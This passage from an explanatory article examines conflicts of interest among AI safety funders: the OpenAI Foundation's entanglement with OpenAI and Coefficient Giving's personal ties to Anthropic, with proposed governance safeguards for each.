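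The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious conflict of interest, since nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI and in January 2026 the two had almost the same board. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, sees this as an advantage because the Foundation will have more to give if the company succeeds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes two other arrangements. When California's non-profit health insurers became companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate governance. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark still controls drug companies but has an independent board.

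The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI had appointed an advisory commission, which recommended a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable and commercial aims, but the advice was not binding and the commission has since disbanded.

The Foundation has funded at least one critic. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a community organizing network in a coalition that campaigns for the Foundation to be more independent of OpenAI. PICO California said the grant placed no unusual limits on its advocacy. But OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits, including members of the same coalition, in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. These examples don't show what the Foundation would do if a laboratory it funded found that an OpenAI model was too dangerous to release. The Foundation could reassure people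 by giving a large sum in advance to a fund whose managers have no connection with OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving has a less direct conflict because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook. But it has personal ties to Anthropic through Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient, reports the accusation without giving evidence for it.

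Coefficient has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It also runs funds for particular causes, aimed at donors who give more than $250,000 a year. An Anthropic employee who gives to one of these funds does not choose which laboratories receive the money. But if Anthropic's staff came to provide most of the money in the AI safety fund, Coefficient would have a reason to avoid upsetting them. Coefficient could publish how much of the fund comes from each AI company's employees, and keep anyone with close ties to a company out of decisions about the groups that evaluate that company.
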